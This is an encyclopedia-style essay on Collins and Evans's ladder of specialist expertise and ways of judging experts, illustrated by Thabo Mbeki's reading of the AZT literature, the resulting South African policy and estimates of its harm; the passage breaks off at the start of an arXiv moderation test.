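# Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding and primary source knowledge as grounds for judging experts

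## The ladder of specialist expertise

Beer-mat knowledge, popular understanding and primary source knowledge are the three lowest levels on a scale of specialist expertise that the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans set out in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). People acquire all three by reading. Beer-mat knowledge comes from a slogan or a single fact, popular understanding from journalism and popular books, and primary source knowledge from a field's research papers. The two higher levels, interactional and contributory expertise, require long contact with the people who work in the field. The scale is one row of a larger chart, the Periodic Table of Expertises, which also lists the ways people judge experts.

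Governments often have to decide about a drug or a vaccine while scientists are still arguing about it. Political decisions come faster than scientific agreement, as Collins and Evans wrote in a 2002 abstract on Cardiff University's *Publications* page, so someone has to decide whom to listen to in the meantime. Much of science studies, the field both men work in, had argued that more people should take part because decisions by a small technical elite lacked legitimacy. Collins and Evans complained that nobody had said how far participation should extend. They called this question the problem of extension. They answered it with a theory that treats expertise as "something real rather than attributed", in the words of Cardiff University's *Key Concepts*, so that people can join the technical debate because of what they know.

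In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Martin Weinel (2016) split a public decision into a technical phase, where people try to find out how the world is, and a political phase, where they weigh preferences and priorities. A stake in the outcome is enough to justify a say in the political phase, but a say in the technical phase requires relevant expertise or experience. The political phase has priority, and a government may overrule its scientists, provided it does not misstate what they think or how far they agree.

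Their example is gravitational waves, the faint disturbances of space and time that accelerating masses produce. Physicists have rejected the claim that strong fluxes of these waves exist. If somebody argued that strong fluxes, together with the effects of living near power lines, might cause cancer, a politician could reasonably take this very unlikely possibility more seriously, but the physicists should not change their estimate of whether strong fluxes exist.

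Relevant expertise does not have to come with a degree. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986 contaminated the sheep pastures of Cumbria, in north-west England, the official scientists treated the problem as one about the half-lives of isotopes and their behaviour in soil and vegetation. As the story is usually told, the sheep farmers knew things about managing sheep on that land that the scientists needed and did not ask for. Collins and colleagues count the farmers' knowledge as technical expertise, and leaving it out as a technical mistake.

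### What people know without being able to say it

The whole scheme rests on tacit knowledge, which is knowledge that people use but do not, or cannot, write down. The term comes from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. Collins came to it by studying scientists who were trying to build a new kind of laser, the TEA laser. His study, published in 1974, found that only those with significant social contact with successful builders could build one. A year later he and Bob Harrison described how Harrison, who had already built one that worked, had enormous difficulty building a second, even though the first stood on the other side of the room.

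*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a later case. Western scientists took about twenty years to repeat a Russian group's measurements of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses its energy, and Collins attributes part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge. He sorted what one scientist can learn by visiting another's laboratory. Some of it is mundane, such as tricks that the host keeps back or that a journal has no room for. The host would gladly explain other things if he knew that the visitor needed to hear them, and he has to show some things by pointing at them. The visitor also picks up habits that neither of them realises are important. At the far end are abilities, such as speaking grammatically, that people exercise without knowing how.

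Everyone who grows up in a society picks up its language, its manners and a rough sense of whom to ask about what. Collins and Evans call this ubiquitous tacit knowledge. Members of a particular field also pick up specialist tacit knowledge, which outsiders lack. People acquire both kinds through immersion, which is prolonged contact with those who already have the knowledge. A graduate student learns physics among physicists much as a child learns English among English speakers.

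Collins (2018), in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups?*, defines an expert as someone whom a specialist community has socialised, whether or not that community's beliefs are true. By this unusual definition, there are experts in astrology, and two experts can disagree fiercely without either being less of an expert. The ladder therefore measures how close a person stands to a field, not whether the field deserves trust. Believing someone because she is high on the ladder requires a further premise about the field itself. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, draws that premise from general social knowledge, such as knowing to trust astronomers over astrologers on the subject of stars.

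### The five rungs

**Beer-mat knowledge** is named after a real kind of beer mat printed with a short explanation of how a hologram works. Someone who has read the mat can repeat the explanation, and might score a point with it in a pub quiz, but cannot make a hologram or say why one has come out badly. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises*, a reader's notes on the book, gives a parallel from chess, where knowing the rule for the bishop does not make anyone a chess player. For gravitational waves, the equivalent would be memorising the correct sentence "they are ripples in space-time" and being able to do nothing with it except repeat it.

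**Popular understanding** comes from serious journalism and popular books, and includes some grasp of what the ideas mean. A reader at this level knows that a gravitational-wave detector sends laser light along two long arms to detect a tiny difference in their lengths. She can follow the news and explain it to a friend, but she can't tell how the experimenters rule out a passing lorry as the cause of a signal, or whether they have done it properly.

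According to the same notes, Collins and Evans consider popular understanding fit only for settled science, presumably because popular accounts leave out detail and doubt. When specialists agree, this matters little, because a reader who trusts the account ends up believing roughly what they believe. But when they disagree, the dispute is usually about the omitted material, such as the calibration of an instrument or whether a team's earlier results held up. The popular writer then has to choose a side or present both as equally credible, and the reader may not notice which the writer has done. Tammy Boyce studied such a case, the British coverage of a scientist's claim in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism. Vaccination rates fell across the country, and Boyce's abstract, in the list from Cardiff University, describes journalists balancing sources who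 had expertise against sources who had none.

To use popular understanding safely, a reader must already know whether the science is settled, and a popular account may itself misinform her about that.

**Primary source knowledge** comes from reading the professional journals. Collins describes a reader with fluent language, a general education through university, a working knowledge of libraries, and patience. Such a reader can follow much of the argument in a paper on gravitational waves, quote its figures, and notice when a newspaper gets it wrong. But Collins holds that this reader cannot tell which papers physicists take seriously, because some of the papers they ignore look just like the others in the same journal. Weinel places the South African president Thabo Mbeki at this level at the time he barred public hospitals from using the AIDS drug AZT to protect babies from infection.

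All three of these rungs draw only on ubiquitous tacit knowledge, so a person who has read several hundred papers has no more tacit knowledge than a person who has read the beer mat. The scheme's advice about who should be heard depends heavily on this strong claim.

The next rung is **interactional expertise**, which is fluency in a field's spoken language without the ability to do its work. Collins is his own main example. He has studied the gravitational-wave physicists since 1972. During an especially intense decade from the mid-1990s, he travelled to most of their conferences and emailed constantly with friends in the field. By the late 1990s he found he could discuss their physics with them at a technical level, though he had never built apparatus or done a calculation. According to Collins, someone in this position can make sound technical judgements. He thinks the managers of large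 scientific projects mostly rely on the same ability, and so do peer reviewers, because they have rarely practised the exact thing they are reviewing.

Collins tested the claim twice. Each time, a gravitational-wave physicist set technical questions, and Collins and one or more specialists answered them quickly, without looking anything up. In the first test, other physicists in the field tried to guess which answers came from Collins, a sociologist, and he reports that he did better than the physicist who had answered the same questions. In the second, others marked the answers. Collins scored nearly as well as the panel of specialists and clearly better than panels of physicists in other fields and of non-physicists.

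These results are striking, but they come from one man who had spent decades preparing, and the rules helped him. The physicist who reviewed the book in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* pointed out that the game excludes mathematical questions. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist told him that mathematics was central to the work. The tests support the claim that Collins could talk as physicists do about matters that need no calculation. It is less clear whether that ability is enough to judge a disputed measurement.

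Related tests by the Cardiff group are better evidence that immersion produces the fluency. Colour-blind people, who have spent their lives among people who talk about colour, passed as having ordinary colour vision. People without perfect pitch have had little social contact with the few who have it, and they could not pass as having it.

**Contributory expertise**, at the top of the ladder, is the ability to do the work of a field and add to it. A review in American Scientist (2008) gives performing experiments in a specialised science as the prototype. In gravitational-wave physics, a contributory expert might design the suspensions that hold a detector's mirrors steady, or calculate what signal a detector should pick up. People acquire this expertise through apprenticeship, learning the field's practice as well as its language.

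Nobody has contributory expertise in a whole field. A mirror-suspension designer masters one or two practices and follows the rest through conversation with colleagues, so she is an interactional expert in most of her own subject. She ranks much lower on subjects far from her own, such as vaccines. If she has read a few good articles about them, she has popular understanding, the second rung, like anyone else who has read them.

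### Judging the people who know

Knowing which physicists to believe is a different ability from knowing some physics. Collins and Evans call it meta-expertise, or expertise about experts. It does not simply increase as a person moves up the ladder of specialist expertise, because someone who is bad at physics can still be a shrewd judge of people.

Ubiquitous discrimination is the skill everybody has, to some degree, of judging people such as politicians and salesmen. People apply it to scientists when they ask whether a scientist contradicts herself or seems evasive. Collins and Evans call this *transmuted* expertise, because it turns a social judgement into a technical one. By 2016 Collins and colleagues regarded judgements of demeanour as too unreliable to count in the technical phase. That seems right for disputes between scientists, since a scientist's confident manner doesn't show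 whether her measurements are sound.

Local discrimination has a better record. People living near the Sellafield nuclear reprocessing plant in Cumbria doubted its spokesmen's reassurances because they knew that the plant's operators had not been fully open before. Whistle-blowing works similarly, as does a journalist's discovery that a tobacco company has been paying a research group. None of these people needs to understand the science, but they mainly learn a reason to discount somebody. A resident cannot tell from an official's evasiveness how much radiation is in the soil.

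A householder who has never laid a tile can see that a floor is badly tiled, and an architect can see it faster. This ability, called technical connoisseurship, comes from experience in using or assessing a thing. It works well for floors, cars and computers, where users' preferences are part of what makes the product good. It is much less useful in an esoteric science, where, according to Cardiff University, the general rule is that those who produce a result are responsible for its meaning.

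Downward discrimination is the ability to spot somebody who knows less. Collins and colleagues cite a protester who argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers in developing them. It takes very little science to see the mistake. The skill works only on people who know less, so it fails when a person is wrong about who knows more. Somebody who has read forty papers, for example, may take an immunologist's impatience for ignorance and wrongly conclude that the immunologist knows less than he does.

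The last of the book's five kinds is referred expertise, which a person carries over from another field. The standard example is the director of a big scientific project who has run a different one before. The 2016 paper divides referred expertise into two forms. In the first, the director applies technical knowledge from the old field, which requires interactional expertise in the new one. In the second, he brings only a sense of how scientists behave. For instance, he has learned that the champion of one design will insist that all rival designs are bound to fail, and he knows when to discount that claim. The reviewer in Physics World thought Collins and Evans had undervalued referred expertise. He would rather have a physicist from another specialty referee a paper on gravitational waves than a sociologist who could pass for a specialist in conversation. If he is right, some trained scientists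 can make more of a research paper outside their field than a lay reader can, and more than their rung on the ladder suggests.

Insiders have a further kind, which Collins and Weinel distinguished in 2011 and called domain-specific discrimination. It is the ability to tell which papers and people a field's members take seriously. According to a footnote in the 2007 book, gravitational-wave scientists judged each other's results by considering whether they had worked with the experimenter and found him honest, his history of failures, how he presented his data, the prestige of his university, and his nationality. An outsider could quickly look up a few of these, but Collins and colleagues hold that people learn how much each should count, and hear about unpublished failures, only through immersion in the field.

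An outsider can also judge experts by three things that are open to inspection: credentials, track record and experience. Collins and Evans call these meta-criteria. Each excludes some people worth hearing; the sheep farmers, for example, had neither credentials nor a track record in public debate. According to the notes on the book, experience is the best of the three, though it does not guarantee competence. Collins himself does not think the meta-criteria matter much.

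Everyone on the lower rungs can use social sense, and those who live or work in the right place can also use local knowledge. Reading should widen the range of people they can judge by downward discrimination. On Collins's account, however, no amount of reading gives them the insider's sense of who is credible, which a decision-maker most needs when two qualified scientists contradict each other. It is an open question whether the other kinds of judgement can make up for its absence, and whether moving from popular books to research papers makes readers better at judging experts or only more confident.

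## Thabo Mbeki and the AZT decision

Thabo Mbeki read about the drug AZT for himself, and as president of South Africa he could act on his conclusions. AZT (zidovudine) is an antiretroviral, a drug that stops HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, from copying itself. A woman with HIV can pass it to her baby in the womb, during birth or through breast milk. By 1999 clinical trials had shown that AZT taken around the time of birth made this much less likely, and campaigners wanted South Africa's public hospitals to offer it to pregnant women.

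The government was already refusing to provide AZT before Mbeki said anything in public about the drug's safety. The ruling African National Congress objected to the expense, according to *Duesberg, Mbeki and AZT* (de Saille, 2017). The argument that AZT was too poisonous to use came from Anthony Brink, a lawyer with no medical training. In a newspaper article called "AZT: A medicine from hell", Brink praised the health minister for holding the drug back and compared her to the American official who had kept thalidomide out of the United States. Des Martin, the president of the region's society of HIV clinicians, replied that toxicity was a real issue and that doctors had to watch for it constantly. But AZT cut transmission from mother to child by 67 per cent, and he called it "a medicine from heaven" for that purpose.

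Accounts differ on how this argument reached Mbeki. Nattrass (2005), in *AIDS Policy in Post-Apartheid South Africa*, repeats a report that Ziggie and Olga Visser told him about it in March 1999. The Vissers were promoting Virodene, a solvent they had given to AIDS patients in an unofficial trial. Mbeki had supported them as deputy president and was dismayed when the Medicines Control Council, the country's drug regulator, refused to let them continue. Gumede, in *Mbeki's AIDS denial*, writes that Brink gave Mbeki a manuscript, *Debating AZT*, in July 1999, a month after Mbeki became president. Mbeki then searched the internet and found virusmyth.net, a website popular with people who deny that HIV causes AIDS and call themselves AIDS dissidents. The two accounts are compatible, and in both Mbeki started with Brink's case against the drug and then went on to the research literature.

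### The speech of 28 October 1999

Most of Mbeki's speech to the National Council of Provinces, the second chamber of parliament, dealt with municipal finances and other routine business, and he came to AZT near the end. In *Address of President Mbeki, at the National Council of Provinces*, Mbeki (1999) gave two reasons for caution: people were suing over the drug in South Africa, Britain and the United States, and a "large volume of scientific literature" alleged that it was toxic enough to endanger health. He had asked the new health minister, Manto Tshabalala-Msimang, to find out the truth. He also urged the members to look up the literature on the internet, so that everyone could start from "the same base of information".

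A minute or two earlier, Mbeki had scolded the police for publishing an estimate that victims reported only one rape in 36. The police could not say where the number came from, and Mbeki complained that people had taken speculation for fact. He knew how to ask for the source of a claim, but he named no source for either of his own claims about AZT. According to Weinel (2009), in *Thabo Mbeki, HIV/AIDS and bogus scientific controversies*, his claim about lawsuits was apparently wrong. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, called Mbeki "misinformed" in the Mail & Guardian and pointed out that South Africa's regulator had approved the drug.

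Chigwedere, Seage and colleagues (2008) write in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* that Mbeki announced in 1999 that the government would not provide AZT. In the official text of his speech that year, Mbeki asks for an inquiry but makes no such announcement. The government continued to withhold AZT while the inquiry ran.

The inquiry produced answers quickly. In October, Tshabalala-Msimang had already rejected a favourable report from the Medicines Control Council on the ground that the review process was unsatisfactory. In November, by Gumede's account, she commissioned a review from the Cochrane Centre, part of an international organisation that assesses clinical trials. In December the reviewers reported strong evidence that both long and short courses of AZT reduced transmission, even in breastfed babies. The most serious harm they found was anaemia,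 which tended to clear up after the course ended. The minister filed the report. In February 2000 she told a news conference that she had turned down two reports from the Council because she wanted more information about toxicity.

Mbeki had asked a reasonable question about a drug with known side effects, and within about two months specialists had answered it.

### What the trials had found

AZT was toxic. In the trial that led to its American approval in 1987, some patients taking 1,200 milligrams a day suffered bone marrow damage so severe that they needed transfusions. Concorde, the largest trial in adults with no symptoms or only early ones, followed 1,749 people for three years. About half of them took 1,000 milligrams a day, and the researchers found no significant difference in disease progression between the two groups. Somebody who looked up AZT in the late 1990s could therefore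 find reports of serious side effects and disappointing results in good medical journals, without visiting a dissident website.

American AIDS activists had argued bitterly over this evidence in the early 1990s. By 1999, according to Nattrass, the case against AZT was confined to fringe websites because the drug had worked in pregnancy and drug combinations had worked in treating adults. AIDS deaths in the United States fell by 40 per cent between 1995 and 1997 as the combinations came into use.

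The adults in Concorde took AZT for years, whereas pregnant women would take it for weeks under the proposal. The first important trial in pregnancy was ACTG 076, which an American research network, the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, reported in 1994. Its long course of AZT cut transmission by about two-thirds, the figure Martin had quoted against Brink. But the course cost around $800 and required an intravenous drip, so researchers began testing shorter and cheaper ones.

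*Short-course zidovudine for perinatal HIV-1 transmission in Bangkok, Thailand* (Bangkok Collaborative Perinatal HIV Transmission Study Group, 1999) reports one of these trials, which randomly assigned 397 pregnant women with HIV at two Bangkok hospitals to AZT or a placebo. The women took one 300-milligram tablet twice a day from the 36th week of pregnancy, then one every three hours during labour. Half took the tablets for 25 days or less before labour began. A typical woman on AZT would have swallowed about 16 grams in total, compared with more than a kilogram for somebody who took the full Concorde dose for three years.

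An estimated 18.9 per cent of babies in the placebo group caught HIV, against 9.4 per cent in the AZT group. The short course therefore prevented about 95 infections per 1,000 births, or one for every ten or eleven women treated. The trial was fairly small, and the margin of error on the drug's efficacy gives a range of about 29 to 133 prevented infections per 1,000 births. A two-thirds cut, as in ACTG 076, would prevent about 127 per 1,000 among mothers with the same untreated risk as the women in Bangkok.

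Adverse events were similar in the two groups, so the Bangkok researchers measured no extra harm to set against those 95 infections, but this doesn't prove there was none. With about 200 women on the drug, the trial would very probably have found at least one case of a harm that affected 15 women in 1,000, but it could easily have missed one that affected two or three. The researchers tested the babies' HIV status only up to six months, so the trial could not show whether the drug did damage years later. De Saille also mentions some risk of foetal abnormalities when women take AZT before the birth.

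To cancel out the benefit, though, a hidden harm from AZT would have had to be as bad as HIV infection and affect roughly one baby in ten, or about three in a hundred on the least favourable reading of the trial. Nobody had found a harm that severe and that common. Without treatment, about half of babies with HIV died before they were two.

A better objection was that the Bangkok mothers had agreed to use infant formula. Breast milk also carries HIV, so a baby who escaped infection at birth could still catch it later, and many South African mothers breastfed. *Short-course oral zidovudine for prevention of mother-to-child transmission* (1999) describes a trial of a similar course in breastfeeding women in Côte d'Ivoire. The benefit in South Africa would probably have been smaller than 95 per 1,000, but the Cochrane reviewers had found a benefit.

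Specialists were still arguing about how short the course could be. A trial that began in northern Thailand in 1997 compared the standard course with shorter versions in 1,437 women. The Guttmacher Institute reported that 4 per cent of babies caught HIV on the standard course, and 11 per cent when both the mother's and the baby's treatment were short. For a poor country this was a hard choice between cost and protection. Specialists no longer disputed whether to treat at all. Treatment Action Group, an American activist organisation, had responded to the Bangkok result in *CDC/Thai Vertical Transmission Results Silence Critics* by declaring that further trials of this kind no longer needed a placebo group.

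Mbeki heard the specialists' reading of the literature directly. In January 2000 Michael Cherry, a zoologist who wrote for the journal *Nature*, published a newspaper article about AZT. It quoted Malegapuru Makgoba, an immunologist and the head of South Africa's Medical Research Council, who said he had read nothing to suggest that doctors should withhold the drug. Mbeki sent both men a paper by Eleni Papadopulos-Eleopulos, a biophysicist at a hospital in Perth and a leading dissident. She argued that doctors should not prescribe AZT because its toxic effects were plain and scientists did not properly understand how it was supposed to work.

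Cherry consulted several specialists before replying. According to Nattrass, he objected that the paper contained no original research, relied on old and selectively chosen references, and never weighed the side effects against the infections the drug prevented. One article that Papadopulos-Eleopulos had cited as evidence of AZT's toxicity concluded that the side effects were no reason to withhold the drug in pregnancy. She answered that its authors had been obliged to add this to get published. Cherry gave up soon afterwards. Much of the exchange was, as Nattrass says, too technical for an outsider, but anyone who opened that article could have read its conclusion.

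### From the drug to the virus

Mbeki questioned AZT before he questioned the separate claim that HIV causes AIDS. In October 1999 he questioned only the drug. Five weeks later, in *Address by President Thabo Mbeki World AIDS Day* (Mbeki, 1999), he still called the disease a "silent killer" and told young people to protect themselves. But on 3 April 2000 he wrote to Bill Clinton and to Kofi Annan, the secretary-general of the United Nations, defending the dissidents and suggesting that factors other than HIV might cause AIDS in Africa.

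Furman (2016) argues in *AIDS Denialism in South Africa* that either doubt on its own could have led to a different policy. A president who doubted the role of HIV but thought AZT harmless might have provided it as a precaution. One who accepted that HIV causes AIDS but worried about side effects might have decided that the benefits outweighed them. This seems right for ordinary side effects, but Brink claimed AZT was so toxic that believing him would have been enough reason to withhold it.

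Exaggerating AZT's toxicity adds to the harms in the Bangkok comparison, but denying that HIV causes AIDS removes the benefit, because there is no point in preventing 95 babies from catching a harmless virus. Even temporary anaemia would then be a good reason to refuse the drug.

The best-known dissident was Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley with a distinguished record in cancer research. He held that HIV was harmless and blamed AIDS in the West partly on recreational drugs and on AZT. In 1998 the journal *Genetica* published a summary of these claims by Duesberg and his fellow dissident David Rasnick, followed immediately by a point-by-point refutation. Duesberg's biographer says the summary made a major impression on Mbeki. Nattrass infers that Mbeki either did not know of the refutation or dismissed it.

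On 6 May 2000 Mbeki opened the first meeting of an advisory panel on AIDS. He told the panel that he had prepared by ploughing through "lots and lots of documentation" with dictionaries around him, and by telephoning the health minister to ask what words meant (Mbeki 2000, *Remarks by President Thabo Mbeki at the First Meeting*). He said he was embarrassed to discover that a controversy had been going on for some time without his knowing.

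He also described a 1985 paper he had read from the *South African Medical Journal*. Its researchers had found antibodies to HIV in South Africa only among gay men. Yet within a few years the virus was spreading widely between men and women, and Mbeki wanted to know what had changed. This was a fair question to put to an epidemiologist, but the researchers had called their data preliminary, and a few early cases are a poor guide to how an epidemic will develop. On another occasion, the Mail & Guardian reported, he quoted World Health Organization death figures that were four years out of date. He admitted he had not seen the newer ones, which were on the same website.

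Three days before the panel met, the government had announced 33 names, including three facilitators. Counts of the dissidents among them vary. Sidley (2000), in *Mbeki appoints team to look at cause of AIDS*, said at least half disputed orthodox views. A South African scientist told Weinel that about 16 of the 33 were dissidents. The dissidents' newsletter, in *South African AIDS Debate Panel Holds First Meeting*, counted only ten among the 32 people at the first meeting. The counts differ partly because of attendance, since Papadopulos-Eleopulos, for example, came only to the second meeting, in July. Some counts may also include people who had unusual opinions about AIDS but accepted that HIV played a part.

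Even ten dissidents were far too many if the panel was meant to reflect scientific opinion. Weinel's informant said that it contained nearly every dissident but only a small sample of the world's other AIDS scientists.

The panel also had a much broader task than the October inquiry. Its terms of reference, listed in the report of the Presidential AIDS Advisory Panel (2001), begin with the cause of the immune deficiency in AIDS. Preventing transmission from mother to child appears further down, as one of five settings in which the members were to discuss treatment. They split into two camps over whether HIV causes AIDS. The dissidents wanted HIV testing to stop, and the others wanted hospitals to distribute AZT. By design, the report presents each camp's recommendations separately without judging the arguments. A minister who wanted to know whether to give pregnant women AZT would have learned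 from it only that the panel disagreed. Weinel counts this disagreement as an inauthentic controversy because there was no such disagreement among the relevant experts.

Shortly before the International AIDS Conference met in Durban in July 2000, some 5,000 scientists and doctors signed the Durban Declaration, a statement published in *Nature* affirming that HIV causes AIDS. Makgoba, who sat on Mbeki's panel, was one of the declaration's editors, according to the South African Medical Research Council. Mbeki's spokesman said it belonged in the dustbin, and Tshabalala-Msimang called it elitist. In October Mbeki withdrew from the public debate, but the policy stayed in place.

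### The court ruling and the treatment programme

By then the dispute had moved on to another antiretroviral, nevirapine. It was simpler to use than AZT because it required only one dose for the mother and one for the baby, and in 2000 South Africa was offered free supplies for five years. Cost was therefore a much weaker reason to refuse. The government still restricted the drug's use. In August 2001 the Treatment Action Campaign, a South African patients' movement that also taught its members the science of AIDS, and several other organisations took the government to court. In 2002 the Constitutional Court ruled that the government had to provide a national programme to prevent mother-to-child transmission.

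Treatment for adults who were already ill took longer. In October 2003 the cabinet committed the government to providing combinations of antiretrovirals in public hospitals, and the programme began the following year. Tshabalala-Msimang kept calling the drugs poison and promoting garlic, lemon and beetroot. By the end of 2005 about 23 per cent of the people who needed treatment were getting it, compared with 85 per cent in neighbouring Botswana. De Saille dates the real change to 2009, after Mbeki had left office.

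### Counting the harm

Chigwedere and colleagues estimated the harm caused by the delay between 2000 and 2005. To estimate preventable infections in babies, they assumed that 60,000 a year caught HIV from their mothers. They then estimated what share of mothers received preventive drugs, and what share could have received them if the government had started in 2000 and expanded steadily. They multiplied 60,000 by the shortfall and by 47 per cent, the reduction in transmission from a single dose of nevirapine in one trial. In 2004, for example, the shortfall was 35 percentage points, which gives 60,000 × 0.35 × 0.47 = 9,870 infections.

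| Year | Mothers who received the drugs | Mothers who could have received them | Avoidable infections in babies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | under 3% | 5% | 564 |
| 2001 | under 3% | 15% | 3,384 |
| 2002 | under 3% | 25% | 6,204 |
| 2003 | 5% | 35% | 8,460 |
| 2004 | 10% | 45% | 9,870 |
| 2005 | under 30% | 55% | 7,050 |

The total is 35,532 infections. More than 70 per cent of them fall in 2003 to 2005, after the court had ruled, so the figure reflects years of refusal and slow delivery and cannot be attributed to the October 1999 speech. It is also based on nevirapine throughout and provides no direct evidence about AZT.

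The result depends most on how many women the clinics could have reached. If coverage had risen to only 40 per cent by 2005, the total would have been 18,000. At 70 per cent it would have been 44,000, and using the health department's higher estimate of infected babies gives 62,000. Allowing for infection through breast milk lowers the main estimate to 31,000.

The same paper's better-known figure, 334,300 lives, concerns adults with AIDS who died without treatment, and was calculated in a similar way. In 2005 about 320,000 people died of AIDS. Only 23 per cent of those in need were on treatment, and the researchers thought 50 per cent could have been. Applying the difference of 27 percentage points to the 320,000 deaths gives 86,400 lives lost that year. A "lost life" means somebody who died without the 6.7 extra years that treatment would have given on average. The total ranges from 226,800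 to 503,300, depending on the assumptions about coverage.

Both calculations attribute the whole shortfall to the government's decisions. Mbeki has disputed the adult figure, and South Africa may not have had enough clinics and staff to expand so fast. Chigwedere and colleagues reply that Botswana and Namibia, with similar resources per person, did considerably better than they had assumed South Africa could do. They add that the government held up a $72 million grant to the province of KwaZulu-Natal in 2002, when money was supposedly the obstacle. These are good replies, though Botswana has a much smaller population.

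Nattrass made a separate estimate by comparing South Africa with the Western Cape, a province that defied national policy and provided the drugs, which avoids some of the problems of using another country. According to AIDSTruth's *New study confirms that AIDS denialism caused more than 330 000 deaths*, she found that matching the province's record would have prevented about 343,000 deaths and 171,000 infections between 1999 and 2007. Furman gives the same numbers for 1999 to 2002. This is probably a mistake, because Chigwedere and colleagues estimated that only about 74,000 adult lives had been lost by the end of 2002.

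*Estimating the impact of antiretroviral treatment on adult mortality trends*, which presents a later model, estimates that South Africa's programme prevented 1.72 million adult deaths between 2000 and 2014, and that a swift start and high uptake could have prevented 2.20 million. The difference is 480,000, but it includes several years after Mbeki's presidency and compares the real programme with a very good one.

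*A note concerning Primary Source Knowledge* (Collins, Ginsparg and Reyes-Galindo, 2017) gives a much lower number. It states that the result of Mbeki's advice to parliamentarians, "it has been said, was 10,000 avoidable deaths". It gives no source or period for the figure and does not say whether it counts babies, adults or both. The avoidable infections in babies for 2000 to 2002 add up to 10,152, but those are infections rather than deaths, and the resemblance may be chance. Infections in babies are the closest available measure for the question Mbeki raised in October 1999, whether pregnant women should get AZT, and the lowest estimate of those infections is 18,000.

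## The view that reading papers without immersion misleads

Mbeki told parliament that everyone could start from the same information by reading the AZT literature. Weinel (2007) argues in *Primary source knowledge and technical decision-making* that this was Mbeki's mistake, because primary source knowledge is not enough to decide a technical question. He says it allowed Mbeki to present the claims of a few mavericks as a serious part of the debate.

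Weinel's objection would stand even if Mbeki had understood every word of the papers. Weinel grants that outsiders can find a well-written paper surprisingly accessible, and that the abstract alone may give them a rough but sufficient idea of it.

### What the paper leaves out

On this view, someone who only reads a paper doesn't learn whether anyone in the field believes it. Weinel describes science as a predominantly oral culture. Publishing a result is only the first hurdle, and scientists largely decide whether to believe it when they meet at conferences and workshops.

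Talk matters because experiments alone may not settle a dispute. Suppose one team reports a signal and another fails to find it. The first team can reply that the second did the experiment badly. The main sign that someone has done a difficult experiment well is that it gave the right result, but the teams disagree about what the right result is. Collins calls this the experimenter's regress. In practice, scientists escape it by judging the people who did the work, and little of this judgment gets into print beyond an occasional comment and reply.

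Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, gives the example of Joseph Weber, who founded the ground-based search for gravitational waves. By about 1975, most of his colleagues no longer believed his claims to have detected any. In 1984 he published calculations implying that his detectors, which were room-temperature metal bars, were far more sensitive than other physicists thought. They rejected the calculations at conferences during the 1980s but didn't write up their objections, because nothing practical depended on the matter.

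By 1992, Weber was lobbying the US Congress not to fund LIGO, a laser observatory that would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, arguing that his bars could do the job. The physicist Leonid Grischuk then published a refutation. According to Weinel, Grischuk wrote it to protect LIGO's funding, since physicists already believed that Weber was wrong. Someone who read Weber's and Grischuk's papers in a library that year could reasonably have concluded that the argument had just begun, although among physicists it had been over for years.

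Weinel separates explicit rejection, when scientists argue against a claim, from implicit rejection, when they simply ignore it. Once they ignore a claim, they stop publishing criticism that a reader could find. Collins and colleagues describe such ignored papers as "past their sell-by date". The phrase suits work by people who once led their field, for whom the usual signs of quality can be badly misleading. Linus Pauling had won two Nobel prizes, yet very few scientists took his later papers on curing cancer with high doses of vitamin C seriously. A reader who went by credentials and track record would have ranked those papers highly.

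Physicists who ignored Weber's later papers did so because of what they knew about Weber, which required no physics. In *Transmuted Expertise*, Collins and Weinel (2011) treat this kind of judgment, domain-specific discrimination, as a social skill that specialists apply to one another.

Without the insiders' knowledge, a reader has to rank papers by something else. Weinel (2010), in *Technological Decision-Making Under Scientific Uncertainty*, examined Mbeki's public statements to see what he had relied on. Mbeki mentioned the volume of the critical literature and its writers' prizes and professorships. He praised one review by Papadopulos-Eleopulos and her colleagues for its length and its "millions of references", and called the journal "very senior". Weinel found only one occasion when Mbeki gave a technical reason, when he repeated that review's claim about how the body processes AZT.

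Cherry, the zoologist to whom Mbeki had sent the same review, searched for peer-reviewed articles on AZT, found 6,472, and saw that the review ignored almost everything from the previous five years. Nattrass looked up how often other journals cited the journal that had published the review. The count for 2004 was 1,148, against 159,498 for the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

As Weinel argues, this contrast shows that people's judgements of credibility differ in quality, but it fits badly with the claim that a reader needs immersion in the field. Cherry studied animals and Nattrass was an economist, and neither had worked on HIV drugs. They did a literature search and a citation count, which anybody with access to a good library could have done. Weinel attributes their success to familiarity with science in general. If he is right, knowing how reviews and journals work was enough to raise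 serious doubts about this paper, and that knowledge is much easier to acquire than a place among AIDS researchers. Cherry did, however, turn to specialists to judge the review's technical content.

Judging whether a scientific question is open matters for policy because a government has more freedom to choose when scientists disagree. Calling a question controversial implies that at least two answers deserve a hearing, so a person must judge credibility before saying that a controversy exists. Weinel points out that Duesberg still denied in 2010 that HIV causes AIDS, and that his denial did not make the cause of AIDS an open question. He concludes that people who can rely only on everyday social sense should not help judge whether a scientific question is open.

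### Credibility when the decision is due

Collins and colleagues argue that a minister deciding about a drug can only use what the relevant specialists believe at the time. They do not claim that the ignored papers are false or their authors incompetent. They expect that those authors hope to be vindicated, and they accept that a scientific consensus can change.

Weinel uses the same reasoning to separate policy from research. He thinks the British government was right not to change its vaccination programme in response to the 1998 scare about autism, but would still have supported more research into the suspected link.

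By this standard, a politician who backs a paper that specialists ignore has made a mistake even if the paper later turns out to be right, just as it's a mistake to bet the rent on a long shot that happens to win. This is defensible only if specialists are right more often than the papers they ignore, which the argument about reading doesn't establish.

### The arXiv test

Collins and two physicists, Paul Ginsparg and Luis Reyes-Galindo, tested whether a discredited paper can be recognized from its text. Ginsparg founded arXiv, the website where physicists post their papers, usually before journal publication. Reyes-Galindo had moved from physics into sociology. By 2015 arXiv was receiving about 100,000 submissions a year, far more than its volunteer moderators could read, so software picks out the ones that need a closer look. The rest generally go online without further review. Ginsparg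 ran this software on four papers that insiders discounted.

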